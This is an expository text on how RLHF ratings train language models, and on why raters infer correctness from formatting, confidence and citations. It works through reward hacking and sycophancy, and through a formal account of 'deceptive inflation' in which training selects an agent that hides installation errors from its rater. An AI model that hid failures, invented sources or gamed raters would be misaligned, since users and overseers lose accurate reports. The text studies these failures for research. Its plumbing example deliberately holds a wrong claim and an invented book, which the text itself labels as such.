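# Formatting, confidence and citations as cues that shape raters' beliefs about quality

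## How human ratings train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they will choose, and the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model predicts people will choose. Much of the style of today's chat assistants, including their warmth and formatting, comes from this training.

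Raters are the people who compare answers, either as paid annotators or as ordinary users who vote. They often cannot tell whether an answer is correct, but they can see whether it has tidy headings, a confident tone, specialist vocabulary and a reference, and they judge it partly by these features.

### From a choice to a training signal

A developer begins with a base model, which has learnt from a huge amount of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). It continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B receives the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. The developer therefore first trains the model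 on written examples of questions with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. After that, the model produces recognisable answers that raters can compare.

In a comparison, the rater reads a prompt and two answers to it, and picks one. In an early interface at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, raters marked their choice on an eight-step scale with no midpoint, which ruled out ties. The developers then reduced each mark to a win or loss for training. On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, users type their own prompts and vote between two anonymous models. The records of these choices, called preference data, each contain a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, but usually no reason for the choice. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need not be correct, because both answers may have been wrong.

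The developer next fits a reward model to the preference data. This is typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

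$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. It equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises relative to the other.

Suppose answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that 73 raters in 100 will choose A. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. Fitting reverses the calculation. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the difference that fits best is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is 0.99. A real data set contains comparisons for many prompts, and the reward model has to find features of the text that account for all of them together. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model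 gave to the rater's actual choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 for a vote for A and 1.31 for a vote for B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It warns that the score reflects whatever aspects of the answer the rater was using. If raters went by layout rather than accuracy, the score measures layout, and the fitting procedure works the same way in either case.

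In the last step the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model holds the process in check. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write down the ideal result of this bargain:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

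Here π(y) is the probability that the model writes answer y, r(y) is the answer's score, and β is the strength of the training pressure. If the starting model writes A and B equally often, then at β = 1 the trained model writes A about 2.7 times as often as B, which matches the ratio of the raters' votes. At β = 3 it writes A about 20 times as often, even though more than a quarter of the raters preferred B.

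Developers vary this process. Some use direct preference optimisation, which applies the preference data to the language model without a separate reward model. Many now use another AI system to make some of the comparisons, and Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is not public. Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics and code, also makes up a growing share of training. Human judgements are therefore one of several influences on current assistants, and outsiders cannot tell how large that influence is.

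### Correctness, rating and score

An answer's correctness, the rating a person gives it and the score a reward model predicts are three different things. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives each its own symbol. The developer wants correctness, but establishing it may take several experts with no time limit. Ratings are more practical to collect, usually from one person in a hurry. The score, an automatic imitation of the rating, is even easier to obtain, and it is the only one of the three that the training algorithm uses directly.

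In one experiment, Wen and colleagues had students experienced in Python rate solutions to programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test in a benchmark that averages 34 tests per problem. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it. In a pilot study, the researchers noticed that such raters wrote only two or three simple tests of their own, so instead of a trained reward model they used a crude rule that scored a program 1 if it passed the two easiest tests. The students' verdicts correlated with this rule at 0.59, almost as strongly as with one another's verdicts (0.63), but with actual correctness at only 0.49.

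When human ratings train a model, the rater may accept a wrong answer, or the reward model may mispredict the rater. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct. As an example of the second failure, Lambert mentions models that learnt to repeat rare tokens because the reward model scored them highly, though no person had asked for such text. A developer who reads a few samples will spot the repeated tokens at once. Reading samples helps much less with a wrong answer that looks right, because it can mislead the developer too. This difference is the basis for distinguishing exploits of the text's features from exploits of the rater's beliefs.

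### Why raters often cannot check

Preference data rely on the sensible idea that it is easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. This is clearly true for a short poem about a goldfish, but less clear for a question about a long document.

Wen and colleagues also ran a reading task, with passages of about 5,000 tokens, a question on each, and two possible answers. Evaluators saw the passage together with a model's choice and its argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They used all of that time. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, most of whom said they were teachers, writers, editors or college students, and they earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one. Even on output from the model before any reinforcement learning, they were wrong between 41% and 43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.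 Conditions are probably worse on public voting sites, where, according to the same paper, anonymous, untrained users may spend about a minute on a comparison.

Time is only part of it. Some errors are visible on the page and some require knowledge from elsewhere. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. On whether an answer had refused the request, agreement between workers was 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On whether it contained a factual error, agreement fell to 0.64. Anyone can see a refusal, whereas a factual error has to be looked up. A second group of workers then gave the same texts an overall mark from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked. Refusals lowered that mark most. Factual errors lowered it too, but by much less, which is what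 one would expect if many of them went unnoticed. (It would also follow if the workers noticed them and did not much mind, and the overall mark cannot separate the two.)

Long answers make matters worse because an answer with a dozen claims needs a dozen checks, and the rater still has only a few minutes.

Random rating errors largely cancel over thousands of comparisons. But *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions can err in the same direction, and that the usual quality control misses these errors because it looks for raters who disagree with their colleagues. The same argument applies to raters who cannot check an answer and all rely on the same cues.

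### The same answer, plain and dressed up

An invented example shows the signs in question. Someone asks what happens if they connect a copper water pipe to a steel one. A plain answer might run:

> If you join a copper pipe straight to a steel one, the copper will probably corrode first, because water lets a current flow between the two metals. An insulating fitting between the pipes stops this.

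Here is the answer again after some dressing up:

> **Direct copper-to-steel pipe joints**
>
> - **Effect:** The copper will corrode first. Water is an electrolyte and sustains a galvanic current between the dissimilar metals.
> - **Remedy:** Install a dielectric union between the pipes. It interrupts the galvanic current.
>
> Source: Harlow and Venn, *Corrosion in Domestic Pipework*, chapter 4.

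The advice is the same and contains the same mistake. In a joint between copper and steel, the steel corrodes, not the copper. The book is invented, like the rest.

The second version differs from the first in four ways. It uses markdown, a simple notation that chat programs turn into headings, bold type and bullet points. It drops "probably", which makes the wording more assertive. It uses technical terms (electrolyte, galvanic, dielectric) where the first version used everyday ones, and it gives a reference. Dropping "probably" changes how confident the answer sounds, but both versions tell the reader the same things about pipes.

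Each of these is a cue, a feature of an answer from which raters infer something they haven't checked, above all whether the answer is correct. A plumber would reject both versions. A rater who knows nothing about pipes has little but the cues to go on, and may well reason that people who write "dielectric union" tend to know about plumbing.

Now suppose that 65 out of 100 raters choose the second version. The best-fitting reward model scores it higher by the natural logarithm of 65/35, or 0.62, even though both answers are wrong in exactly the same way. Some of those 65 raters may have found the bullet points easier to read, and others may have thought the second answer was more reliable. The preference data records their votes identically, so the reward model treats them the same.

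### Sycophancy

Sycophancy in a language model is the habit of telling users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a mistaken opinion. Some researchers define it more broadly than others. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) use the word for any case in which a model seeks human approval in unwanted ways. Shapira and colleagues restrict it to affirming a user's stated or implied position when that position conflicts with the facts or sound judgement. The pipe answer could count as sycophancy under the first definition if its trimmings were there to win approval, but not under the second, because the person asking had expressed no view to agree with.

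Sycophancy is usually attributed to the human ratings used in training. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data for 23 features, then tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, although raters also favoured truthful answers.

Newer work suggests that some sycophancy arises before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured three families of open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, and the preference stage raised it in only four of nine comparisons. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that base models already lean towards an answer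 suggested in the prompt, while the tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects develops largely in the later stages.

The dispute is about whether sycophancy is the same sort of fault as wordiness. Models trained on ratings also tend to write too much, and Lambert regards wordiness and formatting habits as easier to detect and correct than sycophancy. If sycophancy is nonetheless the same sort of fault, developers may be able to train it away once they measure it properly. But if sycophantic answers get high ratings by changing what raters believe to be correct, developers would have to rely on raters who have already been persuaded by those answers to identify the fault.

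## Exploits of text features and exploits of rater beliefs

The headings and the invented book raise the pipe answer's score without improving its advice. An exploit is any change that raises an answer's rating or reward without making the answer better. When training pushes a language model towards such changes, researchers call this reward hacking. Neither term implies that the model intends anything.

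Exploits seem to come in two kinds. A surface exploit supposedly works through a feature of the text itself, such as length or layout. A belief exploit works by giving the rater a false or inflated belief about the answer. Whether a heading is a surface exploit or a belief exploit depends on how it raises the score, which it could do in four ways.

### From a feature to a score

A heading may make the answer better. Someone with a leaking pipe finds the fix sooner if a bold label marks it, so a rater who gives credit for the label is judging correctly, and the label is not an exploit.

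Raters may also like headings for their own sake. The direct path is the effect of a feature on the rating when the rater's belief about correctness stays fixed. For example, a plumber might know that two answers to a question about pipes are both wrong, and still vote for the one with bullet points because it looks neater.

In the belief path, a cue changes the rater's vote by changing the rater's belief about correctness. The rater sees the bullet points, assumes the writer knows about plumbing, becomes more confident that copper corrodes first, and votes accordingly.

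Finally, on the reward-model path, the reward model may respond to a feature in a way that human raters do not. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a pure case of this. The simulated people care only about content, but a hidden factor, user engagement, affects both the quality and the length of answers, so the two are correlated in the data. The learnt reward gives length some weight of its own, so padding raises an answer's score.

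A causal diagram can show all four possibilities, with an arrow from A to B wherever changing A would change B. The text feature has arrows to the answer's quality, the rater's belief about that quality, the rating, and the reward model's score. Quality and belief each have an arrow to the rating, which has an arrow to the score because the reward model learns from ratings. Quality also has an arrow to belief, because a correct answer is easier to believe if the rater can check it, but this effect is weak when the rater can't.

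Published diagrams are often simpler. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the contents of an answer into factors that matter to the true reward and spurious ones such as length or style, and draws an arrow from each group to the learnt reward. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) similarly separates causal attributes, such as factuality, from spurious ones, such as style. This division is enough for a developer who wants the score to ignore style, but it doesn't explain why raters voted for the style, because the graph in *Factored Causal Representation Learning* doesn't include what the rater believes.

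If the contributions simply add up, which is a simplification, an exploit changes the score by

$$\Delta r = d + w\,\Delta b + m$$

where d is the contribution of the direct path and m that of the reward-model path. Δb is the change in the rater's estimate of the probability that the answer is correct, and w is how much higher raters place an answer they are sure is right than one they are sure is wrong. In the pipe example the score rose by 0.62. That figure comes straight from the votes, so m is zero. Perhaps the raters just liked the trimmings, so that d is 0.62 and their beliefs did not move. Or perhaps d is zero, w is 3.1, and the trimmings lifted their estimate from 50% to 70%. Either way 65 raters in 100 choose the dressed-up answer.

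### Sorting by the text or by the rater

The two kinds of exploit sound distinct partly because people sort them in two ways without noticing the difference.

One can sort exploits without raters, by what changes in the text. An exploit counts as surface if the two versions make the same claims and differ only in length, layout or wording, and as belief if the new version adds a false claim. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, works this way. It feeds a reward model pairs of answers that differ in one respect, such as the same content at three or four times the length, or in an authoritative tone instead of a hedged one, and records the difference in score. This shows a developer which edits raise the score, but not whether raters who reward those edits have changed their minds about the facts.

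Another way to classify exploits is by what they change in the rater. An exploit that gives the rater a false or inflated belief is then a belief exploit, however small the edit. One that works by the direct path or the reward-model path is a surface exploit.

The two methods agree in clear cases. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model, trained against a reward model built from Stack Exchange votes, learnt to write longer answers of lower quality. They classify this as an exploit that does not mislead people. Suppose readers dislike the padding, and it adds no false claims and changes nobody's beliefs. By both methods, this is a surface exploit. But if a model ends its answer to a tax question by falsely claiming to have checked the calculation twice, and the reader trusts the total more as a result, the answer is a belief exploit by both methods.

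The pipe answer is harder to classify. Its bullet points and technical terms add no claims about pipes, so they are a surface exploit when classified by the text. When classified by the rater, they are a belief exploit if the rater takes them as evidence of expertise, but a surface exploit if the rater merely likes how they look. The same edit can therefore be both kinds of exploit in the same set of votes.

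The word "probably" is hard to classify even from the text alone. Removing it changes both the tone and how much certainty the answer expresses, so either label is defensible.

The invented book looks like an easy case of a belief exploit, because the text cites a source that does not exist. If the model instead cites a real chapter of a real plumbing book that doesn't cover joining copper to steel, only the word "Source" in front of the reference is misleading. A strict reader of the text might then call the reference a surface feature, but it inflates the belief of a rater who never opens the book exactly as the invented one did.

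### When raters see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the most exact account of ratings based on mistaken beliefs. In its model, an AI agent carries out a task in several steps, and the rater sees only a log. Different sequences of events can produce the same log, so the rater has to guess what happened. The model represents this guess as a probability for each possible sequence, and the rater judges the log by the average value of those sequences, weighted by those probabilities.

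G is the true value of a sequence of events, and G_obs is the value the rater expects after reading the log. J and J_obs are the averages of G and G_obs over everything an agent does. Lang and colleagues show that if comparisons are unlimited and a given sequence always produces the same log, ordinary RLHF selects the behaviour with the highest J_obs, whereas the developer wanted the behaviour with the highest J.

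The rater can err in either direction. The overestimation error of a sequence is G_obs − G where that is positive and zero otherwise. The underestimation error is G − G_obs where that is positive and zero otherwise. With averages of these errors, Lang and colleagues define two faults relative to some reference behaviour, usually the truly best one:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the average overestimation error is higher than under the reference behaviour, and so is J_obs.
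- **Overjustification:** the average underestimation error is lower than under the reference behaviour, and so is J.

In one of their examples, an agent has installed graphics drivers and can go on to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. If the agent stops after the drivers, the total value is 1. Installing CUDA works half the time, and success raises the total to 11. A failure lowers it to −4 if the log shows an error message, or to −5 if the agent suppresses the message, because the user also minds the concealment.

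A suppressed failure leaves the same log as stopping early. Suppose the rater thinks the two explanations equally likely. The rater then values that log at the average of 1 and −5, which is −2, and the three options compare like this:

| Behaviour | True value (J) | Value to the rater (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |

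Training selects the agent that hides errors. The rater overestimates each hidden failure by 3 points, and failures happen half the time, so the average overestimation is 1.5 points, compared with zero for the agent that shows its errors. This increase in overestimation is called deceptive inflation. When Lang and colleagues ran the training with a simulated rater and these numbers, the agent learned to hide errors. Training would stop favoring hiding only if the rater believed the chance of a hidden failure was above five in six.

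Overjustification happens when raters are too suspicious. In a second example, the agent has installed Python and can add NumPy, a Python package. A successful installation prints nothing by default, but the agent can print a long log that the user would rather not read. Suppose again that half of all attempts succeed, and that a rater who sees no message thinks there is only a 10% chance that the package is there. Relative to having Python alone, a quiet attempt is worth 2 but appears to the rater to be worth −0.25. An attempt with the log is worth 1.5 and appears to be worth 1.5. Training therefore selects the attempt with the log, which is worth half a point less to the user.

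Lang and colleagues prove that when RLHF picks a worse behaviour over the best one because it looks better, the chosen behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. J_obs minus J, which *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) calls the evaluation error, equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The chosen behaviour has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best one, so its evaluation error is larger. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error, which together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, or a lower underestimation error, which together with the lower J is overjustification, or both.

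### A needless citation under these definitions

Chat answers do not quite fit this model. Lang and colleagues leave out cases in which the AI tells people about the outcome, such as a system that manages someone's savings and assures them that the savings are growing. A reference or a confident sentence in a chat answer is close to such an assurance. The definitions can still be stretched to cover chat answers by treating the text as visible to the rater and its correctness as hidden.

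Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. A rater who cannot check the answer gives it a 50% chance of being right when it is plain, and 70% when it includes a citation that supports nothing in it. The citation raises the overestimation error from 0.5 to 0.7 if the answer is wrong, and lowers the underestimation error from 0.5 to 0.3 if it is right. Suppose the citation also wastes a little of the reader's time, which slightly lowers the true value of every answer. A model that adds such citations to all its answers, right and wrong, then has both faults compared with one that writes plain answers. The same applies to a needless heading that makes the answer seem more reliable.

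In this model, a rating depends only on what the rater values and believes, so if raters simply enjoy headings, that enjoyment counts as part of an answer's true value. The direct path therefore cannot lead to a mistake. The reward-model path can't either, because with unlimited data the reward model reproduces the ratings exactly. Errors of belief are the only errors in the theorem because this model's assumptions rule out all others, so the theorem does not prove that every exploit works on beliefs.

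Raters can hold false beliefs about an answer's later consequences as well as its correctness. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes Lang and colleagues' problem from human misprediction, in which the rater fails to foresee how well things will go after acting on the AI's answer.

### Published taxonomies of reward hacking

Wen and colleagues make a distinction similar to the one between surface and belief exploits. They separate exploits that work only on the training reward, which they regard as less harmful, from exploits that also mislead human evaluators. They think misleading people is harder for a model to learn, because training exposes it to the reward and never directly to the human rating. Their distinction works well for isolating exploits of the reward model. It is less useful when a heading wins votes and the question is whether people believed something false or just liked the heading.

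*A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) briefly makes a similar distinction between exploiting the biases of the reward model and those of human evaluators. It lists sycophancy separately from the over-optimisation of formal features, which it illustrates with needlessly long answers. But it attributes the long answers to a human preference for detail, so raters are involved in both sycophancy and excess length.

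Most recent schemes sort by what the model manipulates. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists four mechanisms: exploiting a learnt reward, exploiting visible tests, manipulating the environment in which a program runs, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. None of these refers to what a rater believes. Three more detailed taxonomies say enough about style and sycophancy to compare:

- Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, combined material from eleven public data sets and sorted it into six categories by the type and target of the behaviour. They warn against reading the order of the categories as a scale of severity.
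- Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish four levels. A model can exploit superficial features, produce something that passes for real work (the "representation" level), manipulate the evaluator, or tamper with the environment.
- Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, collected 1,203 pairs of good and flawed answers, with thirteen kinds of flaw in five groups.

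| Taxonomy | Style and formatting | Agreement with the user | False support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quan and colleagues | Output style gaming | Sycophancy | Deception, if it hides how the model got its result |
| Wang and colleagues | Feature level | Feature level, with a deeper form | Representation level, for made-up reasoning |
| Liu and colleagues | Style over substance | Sycophantic hacking | Surface-form mimicry |

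The last column shows how little the schemes agree. Liu and colleagues classify fake or unsupported authority as a matter of surface form, although it can hardly influence a person except by making them believe something. They also classify the removal of proper caveats as sycophancy, so the missing "probably" in the pipe answer would count as sycophantic.

Their benchmark shows what sorting exploits by the text can find. For the professional topics, such as law and compliance, GPT-5-mini rewrote good answers that lawyers had drafted or revised, adding one flaw to each and keeping the length and structure. Across the whole benchmark, eight reward models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs. When the flaw was missing caveats, one of the eight preferred the good answer in only 21% of pairs. That model plainly has a problem with caveats. But the benchmark tests reward models, not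 human raters, so its preference for answers without caveats might have come from the people whose votes trained it, by either path, or from how the model was fitted to those votes.

Wang and colleagues place wordiness at the feature level, among traits that correlate with high scores but do not cause real success. They explain that raters struggle to evaluate complex answers and may prefer long ones because length seems to indicate thoroughness. A rater who reasons this way has formed a belief about the answer. Formatting appears at two levels of their scheme, as a superficial feature and as a way to manipulate an AI judge.

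They apply a similar division to sycophancy. Its surface form consists of stock phrases of agreement, which they think simple penalties can remove. In the deeper form, the model builds arguments for what the user already believes and leaves out the evidence against it. They expect this form to need more complex remedies, but cite no experiment for the difference. This division is also based on the text, since it depends on whether the agreement is confined to a few recognisable words. A developer can find and penalise a stock phrase more easily than a slanted argument, but a user who reads "you're right" may become just as sure of a mistaken belief.

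## Why raters infer correctness from cues

People who know a subject tend to organise it well, use its vocabulary and remember where they read things. A rater who cannot check an answer can therefore learn something about whether it is correct from these cues. How much the rater can learn from a cue depends on how often it appears in correct answers compared with wrong ones.

### What a cue is worth

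Suppose 60% of the answers to a set of questions are correct, and a cue such as a reference appears in 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 600 are correct, and 480 of those have a reference. Of the 400 wrong answers, 160 have one. So 640 answers have a reference, and 480 of them (75%) are correct. Of the 360 without a reference, only 120 (33%) are correct.

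Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds after seeing the cue} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, or how much more often the cue appears in correct answers than in wrong ones. Here it is 0.8/0.4, or 2. The prior odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so a reference raises them to 3, a 75% chance that the answer is correct. For a missing reference the ratio is 0.2/0.6, or one third, which lowers the odds to 0.5, so in this example a missing reference is stronger evidence than a present one.

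A rater who accepts the answers with references and rejects the rest will judge 720 of the 1,000 correctly. A rater who accepts everything will judge only 600 correctly, so using the cue improves accuracy.

Now suppose that training puts a reference in 95% of all answers, right or wrong, and changes nothing else. The likelihood ratio becomes 1, and the true chance of correctness is 60% with or without a reference. A rater who hasn't adjusted still estimates 75% with a reference and 33% without. This rater accepts 380 of the 400 wrong answers, so the false positive rate rises from 40% to 95%. The rater also rejects the 30 correct answers that have no reference. The rater therefore judges 590 of the 1,000 answers correctly, 10 fewer than by accepting everything.

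### When a rater bothers to check

Raters can sometimes look an answer up, and a cue affects whether they do. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs the rater 10, that checking costs 3, and that a check always exposes an error. If p is the rater's estimate of the chance that the answer is correct, accepting it unchecked has an expected cost of 10(1 − p). Checking is worthwhile when

$$10\,(1-p) > 3, \quad \text{that is, when } p < 0.7$$

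When the rater is 60% confident that the answer is correct, the expected loss from not checking is 4, so the rater checks. The reference raises that confidence to 75%, which lowers the expected loss to 2.5, below the threshold for checking. The rater then skips the check that would have exposed a mistake.

Before training, skipping the check was sensible because answers with references were right 75% of the time. After training, the true expected loss from accepting such an answer is 4, but the rater still skips the check, which counts as a loss of 3. The average loss per answer, including checks, rises from about 2.7 to 3.95. Checking every answer would limit it to 3.

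Real raters may have even less reason to check. If a check exposes only half of all errors, it saves at most 2 for a rater who is 60% confident in the answer, which is less than the 3 spent on checking. The figure of 10 also applies only if the rater bears the loss from a wrong answer. A paid annotator spends the time checking, but a wrong answer mostly harms whoever later relies on the model.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, observed a similar effect with human advice. Students, with prize money at stake, estimated people's weights from photographs, helped by a fictional adviser who was either about 95% or about 30% confident. In one version of the experiment, 126 of them could pay a lottery ticket per photograph to learn whether the adviser had been right. Of those with an unsure adviser, 53% bought this information at least once, compared with 35% of those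 with a confident one. Whether the adviser was in fact accurate made no difference to how much they bought. The information arrived only after the student's own estimate was final, so it was a check on the adviser for future rounds and could not rescue the current answer. (How often people open the references in an AI system's answer is a separate measurement, which comes with the evidence on citations.)

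### Signals and their cost

A cue can lose its value because only the way people happened to write links it to correctness. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when such a link can last. In his model, employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but they can see a diploma. He used "signal" for a characteristic that the applicant can change and "index" for one that the applicant cannot, such as age. A signal stays informative only if it is easier to acquire for people who have the quality than for people who lack it.

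In Spence's example, an employer's belief about education is enough to sort workers by productivity, even though education does not change what they produce. One group produces 1 and the other produces 2, and y units of education cost the first group y but the second only y/2. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least 1.5 units produces 2 and everyone else produces 1, and pays accordingly. Getting 1.5 units then raises a worker's wage by 1. It costs the less productive workers 1.5, so they skip it, and the more productive workers 0.75, so they get it. The employer's belief proves true, as it would with any threshold between 1 and 2.

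If education cost both groups y/2, everyone would get it. If the groups were the same size, the employer would then pay 2 to people who produce 1.5 on average, and the diploma would no longer distinguish the two groups.

A human writer can easily give a precise reference after reading the book, but otherwise needs an afternoon in a library to find one. A language model can produce a plausible reference in a few dozen tokens whether or not the answer is right, and it can add headings or a firmer tone about as easily. Spence remarks that people who get an education need not think of themselves as signalling, and the same is true of a model that produces these cues.

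Reputation could in principle make cues reliable even when a poor answer can display them as easily as a good one. Spence set reputation aside because job seekers enter the market too rarely to build one. A chat assistant answers enough questions to build one, but on a site like Arena the models are anonymous until the vote, so raters cannot take a model's earlier mistakes into account.

### The confidence heuristic

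Spence's theory explains when a cue deserves trust, and psychologists have studied when people trust one. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) tested what they named the confidence heuristic, the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In three experiments, students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the stated chances roughly matched how often the stocks rose, and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Two thirds would rather have hired that adviser, according to a press release from Wake Forest University, where Stone worked.

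Sah and colleagues explain that the two advisers always favoured the same direction for each stock, but the overconfident one added 15 percentage points, saying 80% where the other said 65%. Both were therefore right about the same 18 of 24 stocks. Yet in the third experiment, the overconfident adviser's manner led students to believe that adviser had been right more often, which is a simple example of the belief path.

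The students may have preferred the bolder adviser for another reason. An 80% forecast of a rise is closer to the truth than a 65% one if the stock does rise, and this happened on most trials. A student who judged each forecast by how close it came could prefer the bolder adviser without assuming anything about confident people. Price and Stone suggested that students may have found the bolder judgements easier to tell apart. Raters who like an answer because it takes a clear position may have a similar reason.

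### Two routes to persuasion

Theories of persuasion address when people use rules of thumb such as the confidence heuristic. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished systematic processing, in which people weigh a message's arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they apply a simple rule such as "experts are usually right". Heuristic processing takes less effort but is less reliable. She predicted that people would weigh the arguments when having a correct opinion mattered enough to them.

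In Chaiken's first experiment, students read a message that argued for sleeping much less than eight hours a night, or for a three-term university year. It gave two or six arguments, and its author had just praised or insulted undergraduates. Some students expected to discuss the same topic later, and others a different one. Those who expected to discuss the same topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the author's likability made no difference. The others changed their opinions more when the author was likable, regardless of the number of arguments. Students also saw the likable author as more expert, and perceived expertise predicted the second group's opinions better than attractiveness did. That group may therefore have been inferring that the author was right, and not simply siding with someone pleasant.

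*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) describes two routes to persuasion, a central one through arguments and a peripheral one through cues, with a continuum between them. As people become less motivated or less able to weigh the arguments, cues influence them more. In an earlier test, *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) gave students strong or weak arguments for a position they opposed, from sources of differing expertise. According to a summary in Macmillan's *Systematic and Heuristic Persuasion*, motivated students were persuaded by the strength of the arguments, while unmotivated students were persuaded by the status of the speaker, who was either a Princeton professor or a high school student.

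In RLHF, raters may rely on cues because they lack the ability to judge an answer, even when they are motivated to judge it well. Petty and Cacioppo compare a student who has studied for a test with one who hasn't and picks answers by rules such as "(a) is seldom correct". The second student may try hard but have no better way to choose. Wen and colleagues' evaluators earned double for a correct verdict, but the extra pay could not give them more knowledge or extend their three-minute limit.

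The same feature can influence people by either route. Six arguments gave Chaiken's careful readers more to think about. But Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, cite a later finding that people who seemed to be using simple rules agreed more with nine arguments than with three. Wood and colleagues suggest that length becomes a cue, much like references in the earlier example, because people learn from experience that strong messages tend to be longer.

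Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) propose a single route instead of two, in which cues and arguments are both evidence for a conclusion and differ mainly in how hard they are to use. The arithmetic above fits their account more directly, because Bayes' rule applies to a reference and an argument in the same way. For a hurried rater, the two accounts make much the same predictions, since noticing a reference takes less effort than assessing an argument.

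### Ease of reading

Processing fluency is how easily someone takes in a piece of text. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as expected by chance and the easy-to-read ones true more often, although the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

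A common explanation for why easy-to-read statements seem true is that ease of reading feels like familiarity, and familiar statements are often true. Unlike the confidence heuristic, this inference requires no opinion about the writer. As with confidence, it can be useful until something other than familiarity makes the text easier to read. Bullet points, for example, could make an answer more believable just by making it easier to read.

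Technical terms like "dielectric union" may make a writer look knowledgeable, but they are less fluent, meaning harder to read, than plain ones like "insulating fitting". If jargon raises belief, fluency cannot be the main reason, at least for readers who don't already know the words.

### Experts, time pressure and feedback

The four accounts lead to partly different expectations about raters. Some entries below are extrapolations, because the original works do not discuss every case.

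| Account | Expert raters | Time pressure | Feedback on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling | Can judge quality partly without the signal | Matters only if it leaves raters with less direct information | Corrects beliefs about what the signal is worth |
| Confidence heuristic | Need it less on questions they can judge | More reliance on tone | Penalises confident errors, if raters notice them |
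| Two routes | Go by content, provided they care about the answer | More reliance on cues | Changes the rules that people have learnt |
| Processing fluency | Can set knowledge against ease of reading | More reliance on ease | Can teach people to discount ease |

Raters who know a subject should be more likely to recognize a correct answer that is plainly presented. Kurlat and Scheuer (2019), in *Signaling to Experts*, extend Spence's model to employers who can partly observe a worker's ability directly. Some able workers then skip the costly signal, and the better-informed employers hire them. By analogy, a plumber might choose a plain answer about pipes that a lay rater would pass over, but would have no such advantage on a question about employment law.

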